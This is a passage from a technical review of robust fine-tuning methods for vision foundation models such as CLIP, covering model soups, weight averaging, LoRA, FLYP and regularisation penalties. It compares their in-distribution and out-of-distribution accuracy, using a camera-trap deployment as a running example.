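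The evidence on camera traps conflicts. Equal averaging with their large CLIP network raised macro F1 from 39.9 to 46.1 on new cameras and from 52.1 to 55.8 on known ones, although the zero-shot network scored only about 15 on both. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested the smaller ViT-B/16, chose $\alpha$ by ID accuracy, and found that averaging gave plain fine-tuning no gain on known or new cameras. The selection rule can't be the whole explanation, since ID accuracy would have favoured averaging for the larger network. The smaller network's zero-shot classifier scored lower, at 8.7 on known cameras and 11.0 on new ones, so it may have been too weak for averaging to help.

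### Model soups

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco et al., 2022) averages the weights of networks fine-tuned with different training settings, rather than keeping one and discarding the rest, as is usual. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the network that has the highest validation accuracy, tries adding the others from most to least accurate, and keeps each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

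They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with random settings.

| Network | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network by ImageNet accuracy | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second best | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup of 5 | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Averaged outputs of the networks | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The two best single networks differ in accuracy by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift, so choosing one by its ImageNet accuracy risks picking the less robust network. A model soup, which averages the networks' weights, reduces that risk. It is also nearly as accurate as averaging the networks' outputs, which would require running every network on every image.

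An approximate formula for the squared OOD error of an average of $M$ networks helps explain the gain. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, write it as

$$\text{error} \approx \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\text{distance}^2).$$

Averaging shrinks variance, the part of the error that changes from run to run, but it does not remove covariance, which measures how much different runs make the same errors. Varying the settings between runs can help by making their errors less alike. The last term grows with the distance between the networks' weights, so averaging works poorly when runs end far apart. In the soup experiments, networks trained at high learning rates sometimes had a region of high error between them. The greedy rule mostly excluded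 these networks because their individual accuracy was low.

The main drawback of model soups is the amount of training they require. Most groups don't have the compute for 72 runs, although a team that has already searched over settings can make a soup with almost no extra computation. The benefit also depends on the backbone. The gains were smaller for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22K (essentially ImageNet-21K), and soups lowered MSN's OOD accuracy in Singh and colleagues' tests on the full ImageNet training set. Unlike averaging outputs, soups also did not improve calibration.

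Later methods were designed to achieve similar gains with fewer fine-tuning runs. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes Model Stock as averaging the pretrained network with a small number of fine-tuned ones, using a separate mixing weight for each layer. MonoSoup, from *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), needs one fine-tuned network and no data, because it only reweights components of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, MonoSoup improved both ID and OOD accuracy on all five ImageNet shifts, and averaging its result with the pretrained weights worked better than WiSE-FT alone.

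Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' method, GMixout, gets an averaging effect within a single run. It trains a small random subset of the weights for a while, moves a running average part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with a new subset. It outperformed model soups on their five benchmarks. In preliminary tests, they fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's sketches, and none of the existing robust methods they tried beat zero-shot CLIP on photographs, paintings and clip art.

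### Training only some layers

Surgical fine-tuning freezes most of the network and trains one block of neighbouring layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the best block depends on the kind of shift. Unlike in the usual setting, they first train on the original source, then fine-tune on a small set of labelled images from the shifted source. For the camera-trap team, this would mean labelling some frames from the new cameras.

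A two-layer network $f(x) = v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, shows why it matters which layer is fine-tuned. Suppose a new camera changes every input from $x$ to $Ax$, where $A$ is invertible. Replacing the first layer $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the change exactly. Retraining only the head $v$ may not, because the old features may have lost information the head needs. If instead the inputs stay the same but the correct output changes sign, reversing the sign of the head's weights is enough. Changing only the first layer cannot work if the head's weights are all positive, because the output can then never be negative.

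The authors tested this idea on two natural shifts with a CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Layers trained on the shifted source | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Head only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in colour and lighting, which is consistent with the success of tuning the first layer on Camelyon17. Regions differ more in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. The advantage of tuning a single block was smaller when the optimizer was changed to AdamW. In tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage also shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

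These experiments used labelled images from the shifted source both to train the network and to choose its settings, so they don't show that a partly frozen network is more robust on a source absent from its training data. It is also unclear which block to fine-tune for camera traps, since a new camera changes the lighting, viewpoint and background together. The team could compare the blocks on held-out frames, but that takes one training run per block.

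Lee and colleagues also propose a rule that needs only one run. For each set of weights, it divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, and it gives sets with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. On seven tasks, the rule matched full fine-tuning or beat it by up to about two points. However, it may work poorly on some newer backbones because it could give a higher learning rate to their first layer, which SGD already changes too much.

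### LoRA

LoRA restricts the change to every chosen weight matrix instead of choosing layers. It freezes a matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + UV, \qquad U \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; V \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times d}.$$

A typical square matrix in a ViT-B/16 has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With rank $r = 8$, LoRA trains 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. Adding $UV$ to $W_0$ after training lets the network run at its usual speed.

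Training fewer parameters saves memory and often lowers accuracy only slightly on images like those in the fine-tuning set. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of six backbones, and changing its rank from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. *RandLoRA* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 21 datasets and found that LoRA came closer to the accuracy of full fine-tuning with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

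LoRA does not guarantee robustness. It keeps the pretrained weights and can change them in only a few directions, but a low-rank change can still be large and distort features. In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024), LoRA at full rank took a CLIP ViT-B/32 to 78.0% on ImageNet and 48.2% on the five shifted sets. The best single network in the soup experiments, with every layer trained, had almost the same OOD accuracy. An adapter designed for robustness reached 54.3% on the shifted sets and 77.7% on ImageNet, so the number of trained weights isn't the main factor in robustness.

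Li and colleagues similarly found that OOD robustness closely followed accuracy across seven fine-tuning strategies. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, however, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar datasets, so it can help on some tasks. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that LoRA variants built for robustness were less effective on iWildCam than on DomainNet, possibly because a low-rank change is too small for images so unlike the pretraining data.

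LoRA also combines easily with WiSE-FT. Because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, multiplying the product it adds to them by $\alpha$ gives exactly the weight-averaged network. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) does this for a network that searches videos, and scales the head's update as well.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's original training objective with a classification loss. FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps the original objective. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of an ocelot", and continues to train both the image encoder and the text encoder to match images with captions. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

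$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_i\cdot g_j}} + \log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot g_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j\cdot g_i}}\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the image vector and $g_i$ the caption vector, both scaled to length one. The first fraction rewards an image for being closer to its own caption than to the others, and the second rewards a caption for being closer to its own image. After training, the class captions again serve as the head.

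Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with other methods on CLIP's ViT-B/16. They tuned each method's learning rate and weight decay using ID validation accuracy, and ran each method five times. Each cell gives ID performance, then OOD performance. iWildCam is scored by macro F1, and FMoW's OOD figure is accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, with WiSE-FT | iWildCam | iWildCam, with WiSE-FT | FMoW |
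|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 / 57.9 | 82.2 / 58.9 | 48.6 / 35.3 | 48.6 / 35.3 | 68.6 / 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 50.2 / 35.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 52.5 / 37.1 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

FLYP's advantage is clearest in ID accuracy. Under shift on ImageNet, it beats LP-FT only when both use WiSE-FT. On new cameras, it leads full fine-tuning by 0.6 points, but the 95% interval on FLYP's score is ±1.2, so the two are indistinguishable. Even with WiSE-FT, it leads LP-FT on new cameras by only 1.4 points. The results in the table support FLYP as a good default for CLIP, but they don't show a large improvement on camera traps.

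Goyal and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning with the contrastive loss used in pretraining helps, and none of the changes they tested accounts for the whole gain. Freezing the text encoder lowered iWildCam scores by 2.5 points in distribution and 1.3 points out of distribution. Training both encoders with the classification loss lowered them by 2 and 0.6 points. Removing the terms that push an image away from the captions of other images in its class, an apparent flaw in the contrastive loss, lowered the score on a two-class tumour task by 1.3 points.

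FLYP needs a text encoder, so it doesn't work with an ordinary ImageNet backbone or with MSN. The experiments used batches of 256 or 512 images, and smaller batches slightly lowered OOD accuracy on ImageNet and FMoW.

### Penalties on change

A team can also add a term to the training loss that grows as the network departs from its starting point. L2-SP penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights:

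$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2.$$

This is closely related to weight averaging. For a single weight, suppose that the loss near the fine-tuned value $\theta_1$ is $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta_1)^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply it curves. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{h}{h+2\lambda}.$$

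Under this approximation, L2-SP acts like WiSE-FT with a separate $\alpha$ for each weight. A weight that matters a lot to the new task has a large $h$ and ends near its fine-tuned value, while one that hardly matters stays near its pretrained value. WiSE-FT is easier to tune in practice, because L2-SP requires training again for each new $\lambda$.

In Goyal and colleagues' comparison, L2-SP raised OOD accuracy on ImageNet's shifted sets by 3.1 points but made almost no difference on iWildCam or FMoW. When WiSE-FT was added to both methods, L2-SP scored 2.4 points lower than plain fine-tuning.

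EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to each weight, with larger penalties for weights that were important to the earlier task. LwF (learning without forgetting) penalizes changes in outputs instead. It records the old network's predictions on the new images and trains the new network to stay close to them while learning the labels. In Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-RIB tests with an ImageNet-1K transformer, EWC raised average OOD accuracy by 2.8 points and LwF by 3.1, compared with 1.3 for plain fine-tuning and 3.6 for WiSE-FT.

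The right penalty strength is hard to find without shifted images to test on. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, note that methods based on distance from the pretrained weights often need extensive tuning and can leave a network underfitted. They instead constrain the direction of the updates, and report better ID and OOD accuracy than earlier methods. Among recent methods that preserve something other than the weights, CAR-FT keeps CLIP's ability to recognize an image's context, such as whether it is a photo or a sketch, and DiVE, from *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), keeps the geometric arrangement of CLIP's feature vectors.

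### Whether the gains survive better tuning

Papers introducing new methods usually report that they outperform both plain fine-tuning and older robust methods, but the margins between robust methods have become small. The figures below come from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). The OOD column is the average over ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A. TPGM and SPD both limit how far weights move from their pretrained values.

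| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 61.9% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.5% |
| TPGM | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| SPD | 82.4% | 60.7% |

WiSE-FT, the oldest of the four robust methods, has the highest OOD accuracy, but all four are within 1.5 points of one another. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (September 2026) improves OOD performance by a similar amount, 0.9 points over the previous best. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) matches the best existing methods while training only the image encoder.

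Plain fine-tuning looks much worse, but its results are nearly the same as in the 2021 WiSE-FT paper, including 81.3% on ImageNet and 65.6% on ImageNet-R. Five years of comparisons have therefore used a baseline of about the same strength. That baseline may be weak, since OOD accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues found an 8-point difference between two learning rates. If that difference applied in full to their fine-tuned ViT-B/16, its OOD accuracy would rise from 53.8% to about 62%, close to WiSE-FT's 63.0%.

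Even when every method gets the same search, as in the work of Goyal and colleagues, the robust methods' lead partly reflects how researchers choose settings. Choosing them by ID accuracy can reduce robustness more in plain fine-tuning than in a method with built-in protection. This could be seen as a real advantage of the robust methods, since a team without shifted images also has to choose settings without testing robustness.

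WiSE-FT's advantage held up better in a direct test. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, training length, stopping point and L2-SP penalty strength, but none of these changes matched the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy from WiSE-FT's weight averaging. The only alternative that did was another form of weight averaging, which keeps a running average during training. The test used CLIP on ImageNet, and no equally thorough test exists for camera traps or hospital slides.

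Plain fine-tuning followed by WiSE-FT is a more demanding baseline for newer methods than plain fine-tuning alone. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* used this baseline to test a method with two added loss terms. The term meant to preserve old abilities did no better than applying WiSE-FT after plain fine-tuning, although it needed only one run and no choice of $\alpha$. The gain over the baseline came from the other term, which improved learning of the new task.

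The results of independent comparisons also depend on the measures used. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) tested seven alternatives to standard fine-tuning, including WiSE-FT, LP-FT and FLYP. Most improved accuracy and the detection of images from unknown classes, but their effects were mixed across the wider set of measures, which included calibration and robustness to changes such as viewpoint.

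To test a more complicated method fairly, a camera-trap team can first fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way at two or three learning rates and average each model's weights with the pretrained weights. It can then evaluate all the models on held-out cameras. The more complicated method is worth adopting only if it beats the best of the averaged models.
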